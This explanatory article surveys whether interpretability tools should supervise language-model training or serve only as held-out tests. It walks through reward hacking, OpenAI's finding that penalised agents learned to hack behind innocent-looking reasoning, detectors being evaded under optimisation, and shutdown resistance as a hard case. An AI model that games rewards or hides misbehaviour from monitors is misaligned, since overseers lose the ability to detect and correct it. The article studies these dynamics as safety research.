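# Using interpretability to supervise AI training, and whether it can control models without gradient descent

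## How training works and where interpretability can enter it

Interpretability research studies what a neural network represents internally, such as which of its numbers correspond to the subject of a text or the truth of a statement. Developers train modern language models by gradient descent, which changes billions of numbers in small steps until the model's outputs score well on some measure. Because the measure covers only the outputs, a model can score well using a process its developers would reject. Researchers disagree about whether readings of a network's internals should guide training, and whether people could control models by changing those internals directly instead of using gradient descent.

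The idea predates today's chatbots. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Evan Hubinger, 2019) lists four uses that Olah, then the head of an interpretability team at OpenAI, saw for interpretability: auditing finished models, designing models deliberately instead of by trial and error, giving a model feedback on its process as well as its output, and extracting a model's knowledge without letting it act. Hubinger noted the risk that feedback on process might produce a model that only looks transparent. *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022), by Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher now at Google DeepMind, collects 19 such uses. One is to build interpretability tools into the training objective, and the people who discussed the list with Nanda disagreed about whether training would break the tools.

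### Weights, activations, loss and gradient steps

A neural network is a long calculation. Its weights are the adjustable numbers, which stay the same from one input to the next. Its activations are the numbers it computes along the way for one input. The loss is a number that measures how far the output is from the desired one.

A network with two weights can illustrate all of this. It multiplies its input x by a weight w₁ to get an activation h, then multiplies h by a weight w₂ to get the output y. With x = 2, w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 1, the activation and the output are both 1. If the right answer is 3 and the loss is the squared error, the loss is 4.

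Backpropagation works backwards from the loss to calculate how fast the loss would change if each number changed a little. For the output y the rate is −4, so a tiny increase in y lowers the loss by four times that amount. Since y is w₂ times h, and both are 1, the rate is also −4 for each of them. Since h is w₁ times 2, the rate for w₁ is −8. The rates for the two weights make up the gradient. A gradient step multiplies each weight's rate by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weight. With a learning rate of 0.05, w₁ rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and w₂ from 1 to 1.2. The network then computes h = 1.8 and y = 2.16, and the loss falls from 4 to about 0.71.

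Any two weights whose product is 1.5 would solve this task perfectly. Doubling w₁ and halving w₂ doubles the activation h but leaves the output unchanged. The loss therefore determines the network's output on this input but not h. This is why internal readings can add information to training, and why training can sometimes shift a reading without changing the behaviour.

Real models differ mainly in size. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes a deliberately small one, with 1.48 billion weights in 16 layers. Text enters as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a vocabulary of about 100,000. After each layer, the model has 2,048 activations for each token in the text. It uses the final layer's activations to compute a probability for each token that could come next.

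### The stages of training a language model

In pretraining, the model predicts each next token in a very large body of text, and the loss is high when it gives the correct token a low probability. Most of the model's representations form at this stage. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI, divides pretraining into a main run, a "midtraining" run and an extension to longer texts.

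Supervised fine-tuning keeps the same loss but trains the model on pairs of a prompt and a good response. According to a summary of one such recipe in *OLMo-Detect* (2026), this teaches the model to follow instructions and format its answers. Many developers add a round of preference tuning, which uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one better than the other, and raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one.

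In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes complete outputs, called rollouts, instead of imitating example answers. A scorer gives each rollout a reward, and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. The scorer may be another network that has learned to predict human preferences, or a fixed rule that checks a final answer against the known one or runs tests on a program. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, chose fixed rules for mathematics and coding because the company had seen models exploit learned scorers during large-scale RL. Earning reward through a loophole instead of doing the task is called reward hacking.

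Developers also repeat and interleave these stages. DeepSeek-R1 went through a small round of fine-tuning, then RL, then fine-tuning again, then more RL. Anything built into a model early in such a sequence goes through several more rounds of gradient descent.

### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*, rests on comparing several attempts at one question. Earlier methods trained a second network, about as large as the model itself, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the average of the group instead. The model writes a group of rollouts for the same question (64 in *DeepSeekMath*, 16 in *DeepSeek-R1*), the scorer rewards each, and every rollout receives an advantage:

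advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

The gradient step then makes every token in a rollout more likely if the rollout's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Other terms in the objective keep the model from changing too much at once.

If a model attempts a mathematics problem eight times and gets two right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt therefore gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight attempts are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that with right-or-wrong rewards the standard deviation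 also sets the size of the update, so the model learns most from evenly split groups. From the solve rates of about 215,000 problems, they calculated that 44% of groups of eight attempts would be entirely right or entirely wrong.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that, as a side effect, the division gives extra weight to questions that nearly all attempts get right or nearly all get wrong.

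The same arithmetic applies when a developer subtracts an interpretability score from the reward. A penalty that falls equally on all eight rollouts cancels out. But if all eight answers are right and a tool flags two of them, those two get −1.73 and the other six get +0.58, whatever the size of the penalty, because dividing by the group's standard deviation removes its scale. In that group, only the internal signal (any score from activations that training uses) determines which answers are reinforced.

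### Tools that read activations

A probe is a small classifier. Researchers collect a network's activations on labeled inputs, such as true and false statements, and fit a weighted sum of the activations that separates the two. The output is one number, often converted to a probability. An accurate probe shows that the property can be read at that place in the network, but the network may not rely on it.

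A concept direction is even simpler to compute. Wu and Tang (2026), in *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, wanted to detect when coding models pursue illegitimate shortcuts. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences about subjects other than coding. The sentences in each pair were similar in length and phrasing, but only one expressed the concept. For 60 of the pairs, they recorded the activations at the last token in a layer somewhat past the middle of the network, subtracted one sentence's activations from the other's, and averaged the differences. The result, called a difference of means, has one number for each activation, so it is a direction in the same space. To score a new text, they multiplied its activations by the direction, entry by entry, and added the products. The sum is high when the activations point along the direction.

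The right sentence scored higher in all 20 held-out pairs. Those pairs were made the same way as the rest, so this is a modest test. The shortcut scores also rose with the rate of reward hacking when the models later trained on programming problems, which is more informative. Directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated, built with the same method, tracked the hacking less closely.

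Unlike probes and concept directions, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't require someone to name the concept beforehand. Networks represent more features than they have neurons by overlapping them, so a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. *A Taxonomy of Training-Time Interpretability* explains this superposition plainly. An SAE converts the activations into a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero for any one input, and then rebuilds the activations from that list. Its output is the handful of active features with their strengths. A person or another model then labels each feature by looking at which texts activate it.

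Nanda said in an interview with Robert Wiblin that simple probes had beaten fancier techniques and that SAEs had fallen short of the field's early hopes. SAEs are still useful for finding out what a model would learn from a dataset when nobody knows what to look for.

### Where a reading can enter

A developer can use these readings at six points. A method works without gradient training if no gradient step changes the model's weights, even if gradients were used to find the direction or value it inserts. Only the methods in the last two rows of the table qualify.

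| Entry point | What the developer does with the reading | Do gradient steps change the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of data | Removes, downweights or repairs training material | Yes, in ordinary training on the new data |
| Reward or loss | Adds the score to the quantity that training optimises | Yes |
| The gradient | Inspects or alters the update before applying it | Yes, by an altered step |
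| Activations during training | Adds or removes a concept direction while the weights train | Yes |
| Activations of the finished model | Adds, removes or limits a direction as the model runs (steering) | No |
| The weights directly | Changes chosen weights by a formula (weight editing) | No |

At the first of these points, the training procedure doesn't change. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) compares the SAE features of preferred and rejected responses to find which concepts separate them before any training happens. A developer can then remove the examples, or individual tokens, that would teach an unwanted concept. Measurements taken during training can also guide changes to the data. A commenter on *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* (2026) proposes monitoring an internal measure of reward hacking without including it in the reward. If the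 measure rose, the developer would stop training, find and fix the exercises that had the loophole, and restart from a point before the rise.

Bhalla and colleagues give the simplest formula for changing the reward, which subtracts a constant times the concept's score from the original reward to discourage the concept. Adding that term instead encourages it.

Interpretability can also be applied to the gradient, though this is a less obvious place for it. *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, a February 2026 essay by Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, uses the example of a text in which a model does arithmetic in the voice of a pirate. Training on many such texts would improve the model's arithmetic but also make it always talk like a pirate. Backpropagation computes a rate for every activation on its way to the weights, as it did for h above. Goodfire compares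 these rates with the directions of labelled SAE features to list what training on the text would teach the model, including arithmetic and pirate speech. By Goodfire's own account, deleting the pirate directions from the gradient fails because the model still learns the same thing in another way. The company says other algorithms do make it possible to choose what the model learns.

Counterintuitively, a developer can keep a model from picking up a trait by adding that trait's direction to its activations during training. Because the addition already supplies the trait, changing the weights to produce it would not lower the loss further. The developer stops adding the direction when training ends. Other developers instead remove the direction during training, so that the model has to do the task without it.

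The same reading can have different effects depending on where it enters training. Wu and Tang let two small models rewrite the tests that graded their code, and used the shortcut direction to reduce the resulting hacking. Without intervention, one model hacked in 99.9% of test cases after training. Removing the direction from the activations while the model wrote its training rollouts lowered the rate to 72.3%. Subtracting a penalty from the reward lowered it to 64.8%, and scaling the reward down in proportion lowered it to 24.9%. The second model's results fell in the same order. In these experiments, the form of the penalty mattered more than whether the intervention changed the activations or the reward.

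Before using any of these six options, a developer can also design the network to be easier to read, for example by allowing only a few neurons to be active at once, though this may make it less capable.

### Three meanings of "gradient-compatible"

Much of the disagreement turns on whether a method goes well with gradient descent, and that can mean three different things.

Gradients can flow through the interpretability tool itself. A probe is a weighted sum, so a developer can add its score to the loss and backpropagate through the probe into the weights below. *A Taxonomy of Training-Time Interpretability* describes a related design, which trains an SAE alongside the model and penalises the model for activations that the SAE cannot reconstruct. Gradient descent can then use exact information about how each weight affects the tool's reading. In the two-weight network, a penalty on h would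 push w₁ down while the main loss pushed w₂ up, and the output could stay the same. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* predicts that large models will respond in this way, since gradient descent can rotate one direction far more easily than it can remove a behaviour spread across the network.

A method is also compatible with training if its score can serve as a reward. The score only multiplies the update, as a test suite's result does in GRPO, and no gradient passes through the tool, so any tool that returns a number will work. Training can favour only rollouts that the model already produces, and it gets no gradient for changing the activations that the tool reads. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), Nanda lists this design separately from passing gradients through the tool, and considers it an open question how much harder a probe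 is to break without those gradients. Goodfire also runs the probe on a frozen copy of the model while another copy trains. The frozen copy processes the training copy's text, so changes in the training copy's activations affect the score only if they change the text.

In the remaining sense, the effect of an intervention survives later training. An edit to the weights may work perfectly at first and then disappear in the next round of fine-tuning. A steering direction is stored outside the weights, so training cannot erase it, but training can change what the model represents along that direction. Wu and Tang checked for this drift by extracting their three directions again after RL. The new directions matched the old ones at 0.99 or above, where 1 means identical, in runs where nothing rewarded the models for changing them.

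## The case for keeping interpretability out of training

The directions that Wu and Tang extracted barely moved in runs where nothing rewarded the models for moving them. The case against training on internal readings concerns runs that do reward such movement. When a developer penalises a model every time a detector fires, training can stop the detector from firing by removing the unwanted thinking, or by changing it into a form that the detector misses. The two outcomes look the same from outside, and the developer can no longer use the detector to tell them apart.

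### Yudkowsky's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made this objection in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He wrote that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability", because optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly produces more aligned thoughts and partly produces unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect.

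Other items on the list explain why a detector of thoughts would be so valuable. Yudkowsky argued that because developers can calculate a loss only from what they can observe, they have no general way to put a chosen inner property into a model or verify that it is there. Good behaviour does not verify it, because a system that understands its situation can choose outputs that deceive the people checking them. A detector that reads the model's internals might get around this problem. But once the detector's score is part of the loss, it becomes one more observable quantity, and a model can score well on it without having the property.

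Suppose a model writes 100 rollouts, of which 60 are honest and 40 are deceptive, and a detector flags 36 of the deceptive ones and misses 4. Penalizing the flagged rollouts makes the other 64 more likely, including the 4 that the detector missed. If the flagged kind disappears and the rest keep their proportions, deception falls from 40% of rollouts to about 6%, but the detector goes from catching 90% of deceptive rollouts to catching none.

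The remaining 6% should grow only if the task rewards deception more than honesty, because further updates will then favour undetected deception over the honest rollouts. Resistance to being shut down would be a hard case, since staying switched on helps with almost any goal and training would keep recreating the behaviour. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* accepts Yudkowsky's argument but notes that it doesn't establish how fast using a detector removes misbehaviour or reduces interpretability. One way of using a detector might remove a great deal of misbehaviour with little loss of interpretability, while another might remove little and make the model much harder to interpret.

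### Mowshowitz's rule

OpenAI's *Chain of Thought Monitoring* (March 2025) reported evidence of the effect in chains of thought, the text in which a reasoning model works through a problem before it answers. A monitor read the reasoning of coding agents, and the researchers lowered the reward when it found signs of reward hacking. A little reinforcement learning with this penalty produced a more capable agent that hacked no more than the baseline. With more training, the agent learned to hack while writing innocent-looking reasoning. In a simple task with a deliberately easy loophole, the penalised agent hacked less often than an unpenalised one, but still fairly often, and the monitor did not flag its remaining hacks. OpenAI advised developers against applying strong optimisation pressure to chains of thought.

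In *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz turned this advice into a general rule. Suppose a model produces an output X by some method M, and people use a tool T to inspect M. Under this rule, developers should train only on X, never on M or T. He argues that people rely on T to find out when a model is misbehaving, so training on T destroys their knowledge of the model where they most need it.

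The experiment is only indirect evidence about probes, because a chain of thought is part of M and a probe is an example of T. Reinforcement learning acts directly on the tokens of a chain of thought, but only indirectly on the activations that a probe reads. The experiment still shows that a model can learn to fool a monitor without any gradient passing through the monitor. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, described the danger as training against a static monitor. Mowshowitz expects much the same result even if the developer keeps updating the monitor.

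Following the rule strictly is difficult because pressure can also be indirect. If developers repair only the loopholes that a monitor reveals, the ones it doesn't detect will remain. If users can read a model's reasoning, their ratings will reward reasoning that looks good. OpenAI raised both possibilities but had found no evidence that repairing loopholes caused the effect. Mowshowitz is more worried, and counts as pressure any use of the monitor's information that affects this model or another one. By that definition, even the cautious approach of halting a run, fixing the exercises and restarting from an earlier point applies some forbidden pressure, as does discarding a model that fails an audit.

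Even Steven Byrnes, a prominent advocate of research on internal rewards, accepts the rule for today's systems. He says in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) that straightforward versions of such training are almost certainly a very bad idea for language models. He makes an exception for interpretability thorough enough to detect every problematic thought, which he thinks is unlikely to be achieved.

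### The held-out test

Machine learning researchers routinely keep some data out of training. A model can memorise the examples it has seen, so only unseen ones show whether it has learned the task. The held-out test argument applies the same practice to interpretability, so a developer trains on behaviour and then uses readings of the model's internals only to judge the result.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described the testing half of this plan in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He hopes for a "brain scan" that would find tendencies to deceive or seek power, along with other flaws, in the most capable models. Developers would use it as a doctor uses an MRI scan, before a treatment and again afterwards to see whether the treatment worked. If they chose the treatment purely for its effect on the scan, the second scan could no longer show whether it had worked.

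Anthropic tested this kind of check in *Auditing hidden objectives* (2025). Its researchers trained a model to have a hidden misaligned objective, then asked other researchers, who did not know what it was, to investigate. Several teams found it, and Amodei reports that interpretability tools helped some of them. This is evidence that the tools can contribute to an audit, but a test with one planted flaw can't show how often they would catch a flaw that arose by accident.

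A commenter on *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* made the argument exact. A company trains one model after another until it gets one that its detector does not flag. Let p_a be the chance that a model is aligned, p_c the chance that it is misaligned but catchable, meaning that the detector would flag it, and p_u the chance that it is misaligned and the detector would miss it. With illustrative values of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the company discards 30 models in every 100, and 10 of the 70 that pass are misaligned:

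misaligned share of the models that pass = p_u ÷ (1 − p_c) = 0.1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 14%

Without the detector, 40% of models would be misaligned. If the company trains on the detector instead, every model ends up either aligned or misaligned in a way the detector can't catch. Training on the detector is better only if it leaves fewer than 14% of models misaligned, so just improving on 40% is not enough.

Suppose the training leaves the 60 aligned models and the 10 uncatchable ones as they were, and either repairs each of the 30 catchable models or teaches it to evade detection. Replacing a caught model with a new one that passes gives an aligned model 86% of the time, so the training would have to repair at least 26 of the 30 to do better.

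| What the company does with the detector | Misaligned share of released models |
|---|---|
| Ignores it | 40% |
| Discards the models it catches | 14% |
| Trains on it, and all 30 catchable models learn to hide | 40% |
| Trains on it, and half of the 30 become aligned | 25% |
| Trains on it, and all 30 become aligned | 10% |

In this example, training on the detector can at best lower the misaligned share from 14% to 10% and at worst raise it to 40%. The benefit is larger if the training also repairs models the detector would have missed.

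### What the calculation assumes

The company must be able to afford to discard models. With these numbers it trains about 1.4 models for each one it releases, and 9% of the time its first two attempts both fail. Repeating a full run, which Goodfire compares to an astronomically expensive lottery ticket, would cost a lot, but a company could save money by keeping the pretrained model and repeating only the later stages. If a company would release a caught model anyway, it should compare training on the detector with a baseline of 40%, and repairing even one model in 100 would then be an improvement. Competition makes companies more likely to release caught models. Yudkowsky himself doubted that detection would be enough, because if one laboratory refuses to run a dangerous system, a less careful one may still cause the disaster. Detection also doesn't show anyone how to build a safe system.

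Each new training attempt must also be an independent draw with the same odds. If the flaw comes from the training recipe, repeating the recipe will reproduce it. If the company keeps changing the recipe until the detector stops flagging the models, it may find a recipe that produces flawed models the detector can't catch. The selection pressure is still far weaker than in reinforcement learning. Keeping 70 models in 100 is about half a bit of selection per released model (the base-2 logarithm of 1 ÷ 0.7), whereas a detector in the reward influences every group of rollouts in every update.

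False alarms matter less. If the detector also flagged a tenth of the aligned models, the share of passing models that are misaligned would rise from 14% to about 16%, and the company would need slightly more attempts.

*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* rejects a more basic assumption, that each model is wholly aligned or wholly misaligned. It argues that a real model has many tendencies and behaves badly only some of the time, so the right comparison is between one model's tendencies before and after training. This objection is strong for reward hacking, which varies from one rollout to the next, but weaker for a lasting hidden goal, which a model either has or does not have. Supporters of held-out tests worry most about hidden goals of this kind.

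### Training on readings only at the end

A conditional version of the rule allows developers to train on internal readings if they do so only at the end, do no capability training afterwards, and judge the model's safety on the version from before that final stage. Like natural selection, training against a detector removes the bad behaviour that the detector catches and leaves the rest. Later capability training can build on what survived, and another round against the detector then selects for even better concealment. A single round with nothing after it gives the surviving behaviour no chance to develop. Readings from the earlier version remain trustworthy because it was never trained against the detector. Under this proposal, the developer also keeps the earlier version as widely available as the later one.

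These conditions are demanding. Developers interleave their training stages, as DeepSeek did with R1, and any later round of capability training would break the second condition. The final stage might also introduce a flaw that an audit of the earlier version could not find. If the earlier version fails its audit, the developer has to withdraw both versions, even if the later one appears to have no flaws.

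Another argument for waiting until the end is that once the developer has finished testing with a detector, it is no longer needed as a held-out test. A commenter on *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* suggested training on each technique when its value as a test has fallen close to zero. The post instead favors training on readings near the beginning, when the model is less able to subvert them, in the hope that good dispositions formed early will persist. The commenter's proposal assumes that concealment could evolve during later training, while the post expects early dispositions to survive it mostly intact.

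### The dispute over Goodfire

On 5 February 2026 Goodfire published its essay on using interpretability to guide training. The same day it announced $150 million in funding at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026). Critics feared that the company would measure misalignment with interpretability tools, train against the measurements, and sell this service to the developers of the most capable models. The essay described the usual cycle of training, evaluating and adjusting as expensive guesswork. One critic considered that cycle one of the best available assurances that nobody was optimising models' internals to look good.

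*Goodfire and training on interpretability*, a forum question from the same week, asked whether the plan broke Mowshowitz's rule. One respondent compared the plan to a clever design for a perpetual motion machine. Goodfire proposed choosing which components of a gradient update to apply, which is different from penalising bad thoughts. But another respondent said this difference would help only if people could correctly interpret every component, because otherwise the pressure would move into the parts they did not understand.

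Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, who wrote the essay, replied that he would endorse such techniques in a frontier training run only after finding a strong solution to the problem of keeping training and testing separate. He also thought the leading AI companies were unlikely customers, since they would want exclusive rights and had strong incentives to build the tools themselves. He did not rule them out, because Goodfire might want to sell them tools for monitoring finished models, and because a good alignment technique would be worthless if nobody used it on the models that mattered. The main critic found this somewhat reassuring but still could not see where else the profits that investors expected would come from. Both sides thought the size of the effect was worth measuring, but they disagreed about whether a company with a commercial stake should do it.

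The argument returned in July 2026, when Goodfire announced a private test version of Silico, a training platform, and showed it using probes as rewards.

### Behaviour is also a proxy

Defenders of the research ask why the rule singles out internals. Every training signal is an imperfect proxy for what developers want, and developers routinely optimise behaviour heavily. A learned scorer even resembles a probe, because it is a network that processes a rollout and computes a score as a weighted sum of its own final activations. It is most like a probe on a frozen copy, since it does not use the activations of the model being trained.

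This reply shows that activations aren't uniquely unsafe to train on. Developers still need an independent check, though, and behaviour can't easily serve as one if every developer already trains on it. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (2026), by a researcher at Aether, argues that developers may train on any proxy, including internal ones, as long as they keep other measures that are uncorrelated with it for validation.

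Goodfire has proposed a similar division between tools for training and tools for testing. Training tools run constantly, so they must use little compute, and SAEs would suit this. Testing tools need only one thorough run before release, so they could include activation oracles, which are models that answer questions about another model's activations, and AI agents that spend a long time investigating.

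Suppose the company in the earlier example adds detector B, which also catches three quarters of misaligned models and whose misses are independent of detector A's. If the company uses both only as tests, 4% of the models that pass are misaligned. If it trains on A, and every model that A would have caught learns to hide from A but not from B, testing with B reduces the misaligned share from 40% to 14%. B limits the damage, but training on A must still repair at least 26 of the 30 catchable models to beat using A only as a test.

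Measure B offers no protection if models that hide from measure A also hide from B. According to the Aether post, measures can be correlated because they share blind spots from the start or because they degrade together when training optimises one of them. Goodfire concedes that its most successful tools all share an assumption about how models represent concepts, which limits how independent they can be. Researchers also disagree about which training method does the most collateral damage. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* ranks backpropagation through a probe as the worst option. One of Goodfire's critics guessed the opposite, that backpropagation would blind only the probe used in training, while reinforcement learning would teach the model habits that evade many probes.

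### Held-out tests wear out

Keeping a test out of training does not keep it reliable forever, because each time developers run an audit, adjust the training and run the audit again, some information about the test gets into the model. A commenter on *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* described the end point as getting the same results as if the model had trained on the test. Mowshowitz's warning about indirect pressure implies the same thing.

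A detector becomes less reliable over dozens of audits, which weakens any plan to rely on one indefinitely. That doesn't justify using it in training from the start, because it would become unreliable much sooner if training optimised against it at every step. Developers could slow the decline by auditing rarely, or by telling the people who adjust the training only whether the model passed.

### Interpretability is unproven as a test

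The held-out test argument depends on the test being good. If the detector in the example caught only 5 of the 40 misaligned models instead of 30, discarding those 5 would lower the misaligned share from 40% to 37%. Keeping the detector out of training would then preserve very little.

Current tools fall well short of a reliable scan. Amodei wrote in 2025 that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in a medium-sized model, but that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Supporters of the rule can answer that the tools are improving, and that training on weak detectors now might make models harder for better tools to read later. That argument depends on how much training on one detector also makes a model harder for other tools to read.

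Developers' stated practice was still unsettled in early 2026. Anthropic had only recently begun to mention interpretability in its system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, and its use there still looked experimental. OpenAI's advice against strongly optimising chains of thought does not mention activations. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Jeffrey Ladish as saying that Anthropic had adopted the same policy for chains of thought. He also quotes Yo Shavit, who worked on policy at OpenAI, as saying that reading chains of thought during frontier training runs was useful for finding and fixing faults in the reward. Such fixes put indirect pressure on the chains of thought.

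The general convention was to train on behaviour and not on chains of thought or activations, partly because using activations took extra work. One researcher estimated that adding a probe's score to reinforcement learning would take a few days of engineering, but another expected companies to avoid the added computation and the risk of disrupting an expensive training run unless the gains were large.

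## The case for using interpretability inside gradient training

Training on behaviour alone doesn't determine which internal process produces that behaviour. A model that tries to tell the truth and a model that tries to please its graders can earn the same reward on every training example. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* calls this the central reason to distrust current methods, and concludes that developers need to control the internal process as well as the behaviour. It considers rewriting a network's goals by hand far harder than finding a direction that tracks reward hacking, so it expects developers to gain this control through gradients.

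Nanda also argues that some goals are hard to test using a model's outputs but may be easier to test using its internals. His examples are whether a model acted for the right reasons, and whether it behaved well only because it knew that someone was training or watching it.

Interpretability can also make training cheaper. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with McGrath and Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, McGrath described checking a model's factual claims with Google's Gemini 2.5 and web search. Each check took several seconds, and using these checks as the reward throughout training would have cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Goodfire instead paid for one batch of checks and trained a probe to predict the results from activations. The probe costs almost nothing to run.

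### Intentional design

Goodfire calls its plan to control what a model learns from each training example "intentional design." Its essay compares ordinary training to an open-loop control system, which acts without measuring its effects along the way. A closed-loop system, such as a thermostat, measures its effects as it goes and corrects itself. Intentional design would use interpretability to measure what the model is learning, and would correct it by altering the training update in some way.

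The essay's example is the text that does arithmetic in the voice of a pirate. Once backpropagation has computed a rate for each activation at each token, Goodfire compares the rates with the direction of every SAE feature:

score of a feature = average over tokens of (the feature's strength × the inner product of its direction with the gradient)

The inner product is the same entry-by-entry sum that is used to score a text against a concept direction. Suppose a network has only two activations per token, with an arithmetic feature pointing along one and a pirate feature along the other. At the first token, the rates are −0.5 and −0.4 and the features have strengths 2 and 3, which gives −1.0 for arithmetic and −1.2 for pirate speech. The second token belongs to a pirate phrase with no arithmetic, so the arithmetic feature is off and contributes 0. The pirate feature has strength 3 and a rate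 of −0.6, which gives −1.8. The averages over the two tokens are −0.5 for arithmetic and −1.5 for pirate speech. A negative score means that strengthening the feature would lower the loss, so by this measure the text pushes the model three times as hard towards pirate speech as towards arithmetic.

Goodfire's list for the real text also included encouraging language and transitional phrases beginning with "So", which nobody set out to teach. These by-products are hard to predict from reading the data. They are even harder to predict in reinforcement learning, because the model generates the data during training.

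The score has limitations. A feature that is off throughout the text scores zero, even if training would eventually switch it on. The score also describes how the loss responds to activations, whereas the training step changes weights, and many features share the same weights. Goodfire calls the method "somewhat hacky" and wants better ones.

Next, Goodfire would have a language model decide which changes to keep, since no person could review every example. The language model would read the features' labels, compare them with a written description of the intended character, and judge what the trained model should learn from the text. It might keep the arithmetic and reject the pirate speech, or even use pirate texts to teach the model not to talk like a pirate. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit of information about a rollout that may be thousands of tokens long. But the request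 "stop talking like a pirate" identifies what should change, and the labels connect it to particular features.

The last step, altering the update, is the one the essay describes least specifically. Deleting the pirate directions from the gradient fails, so Goodfire aims to reshape the loss instead. Balsam said the gradient should stop pointing towards the unwanted feature. McGrath's example was inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that exploiting loopholes is allowed. A model that exploits one is then following instructions, so training is less likely to change its general disposition. But developers attach the same prompt to every example, whether or not it contains a loophole. Intentional design would apply a correction only where the measured gradient showed that one was needed.

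### What researchers have demonstrated

The measuring half of the plan has the most support. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) describes almost the same calculation. A small model writes rollouts for each candidate problem, and the method projects the gradient at each token onto SAE features. This gives a profile of how the problem would change the model. The researchers use these profiles to select training problems, but they don't change the updates themselves.

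Researchers have also shaped a network's internal processes by choosing its training data. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, measured how a network's internal structures respond to small shifts in its training data, then ran the calculation backwards to find the shift that would produce a structure they wanted. By reweighting the data of a small language model, they sped up or delayed the formation of its induction circuit, a mechanism for continuing repeated sequences. They also trained networks to check whether parentheses balance. Several algorithms solve this task perfectly on the training data, and Wang and Murfet could select which one the network learned. This is direct evidence, on a toy problem, that developers can choose how a network solves a task when the loss does not determine it.

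Bhalla and colleagues come closest to carrying out the full cycle in language models of practical interest. They used interpretability to find unwanted lessons in existing preference data, described them so that people could give feedback on each one, and then reduced what the model learned from them by changing the rewards or the data. Goodfire's work on hallucinations uses a probe as a reward and does not edit gradients, so it supports a different part of the programme.

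Goodfire's essay reports that its current techniques can make a model learn selectively, unlearn, generalise faster and rewire small circuits, but it doesn't describe the algorithms. McGrath gave two reasons for holding methods back. One was commercial, and the other was that if the research turned out to be dangerous, a company that had published everything except the final step would be unable to pull back. Both reasons are understandable, but withholding the methods prevents outsiders from checking the least specified step of the procedure.

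A language model that supervises every update according to a written constitution remains an aim, as does specifying complex behaviours and having training reliably produce them. Several obstacles stand in the way:

- **Related features.** Models tend to represent the days of the week as points around a loop. A correction that adjusts only the feature for Monday would have to wait for Tuesday to turn up in the data.
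- **Useful ingredients of bad behaviour.** Sycophancy almost certainly depends on modelling what the user thinks, which a model also needs in order to work out what the user wants. Developers would have to change how the model uses that ability without removing it.
- **Changing representations.** Features can change their meaning as training proceeds, which makes the labels stale. Goodfire concentrates on post-training partly because representations change much more during pretraining.
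- **Cost.** Some versions add substantial computation. McGrath hopes to recover it through faster learning, since a developer who can teach with one example what used to take 100 can afford to spend 100 times as much on that example.

Neither Balsam nor McGrath recommended the techniques for the most serious uses yet. Balsam advised against using them to make a model less deceptive, and said Goodfire was concentrating on problems such as hallucination, where the stakes are lower and it can measure the results carefully. Before the techniques are used on a frontier model, McGrath would want serious auditing games, like the ones in which Anthropic's researchers searched for a planted objective. The games would need to show that auditors do at least as well on a model trained with the techniques as they would have done if it had been trained without them.

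### Nanda's easiest-path argument

Nanda's position is narrower than Goodfire's. He does not know whether developers should train frontier models on internals, but he wants researchers to find out. He is optimistic mainly because gradient descent generally takes the easiest path to a lower loss, and an intervention can make one path harder. If the task has an acceptable solution, the intervention only has to be harder to defeat than that solution is to learn. It must withstand the full optimization pressure of training only if the model cannot do well on the task without defeating it.

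Training can use a probe's score to lower the reward for exploiting a loophole in a programming exercise. If the model needs 200 updates to learn to solve the exercise honestly and 1,000 to learn to cheat without triggering the probe, it will probably learn the honest solution. Once all its attempts earn full reward, GRPO gives each an advantage of zero, so the exercise no longer affects training. If the exercise is far beyond the model's ability, undetected cheating is the only way to earn full reward. The same probe could therefore prevent cheating on easy exercises but not on hard ones.

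Nanda therefore expects these methods to work best at shaping how a model generalises when the data fit both a wanted and an unwanted lesson. For example, a model trained on bad medical advice may learn just to give bad medical advice, or it may become malicious in general, which is known as emergent misalignment. Because both lessons fit the data, the model can still learn the narrower one when an intervention discourages general malice. Nanda and his collaborators tried such an intervention, and he says it worked somewhat.

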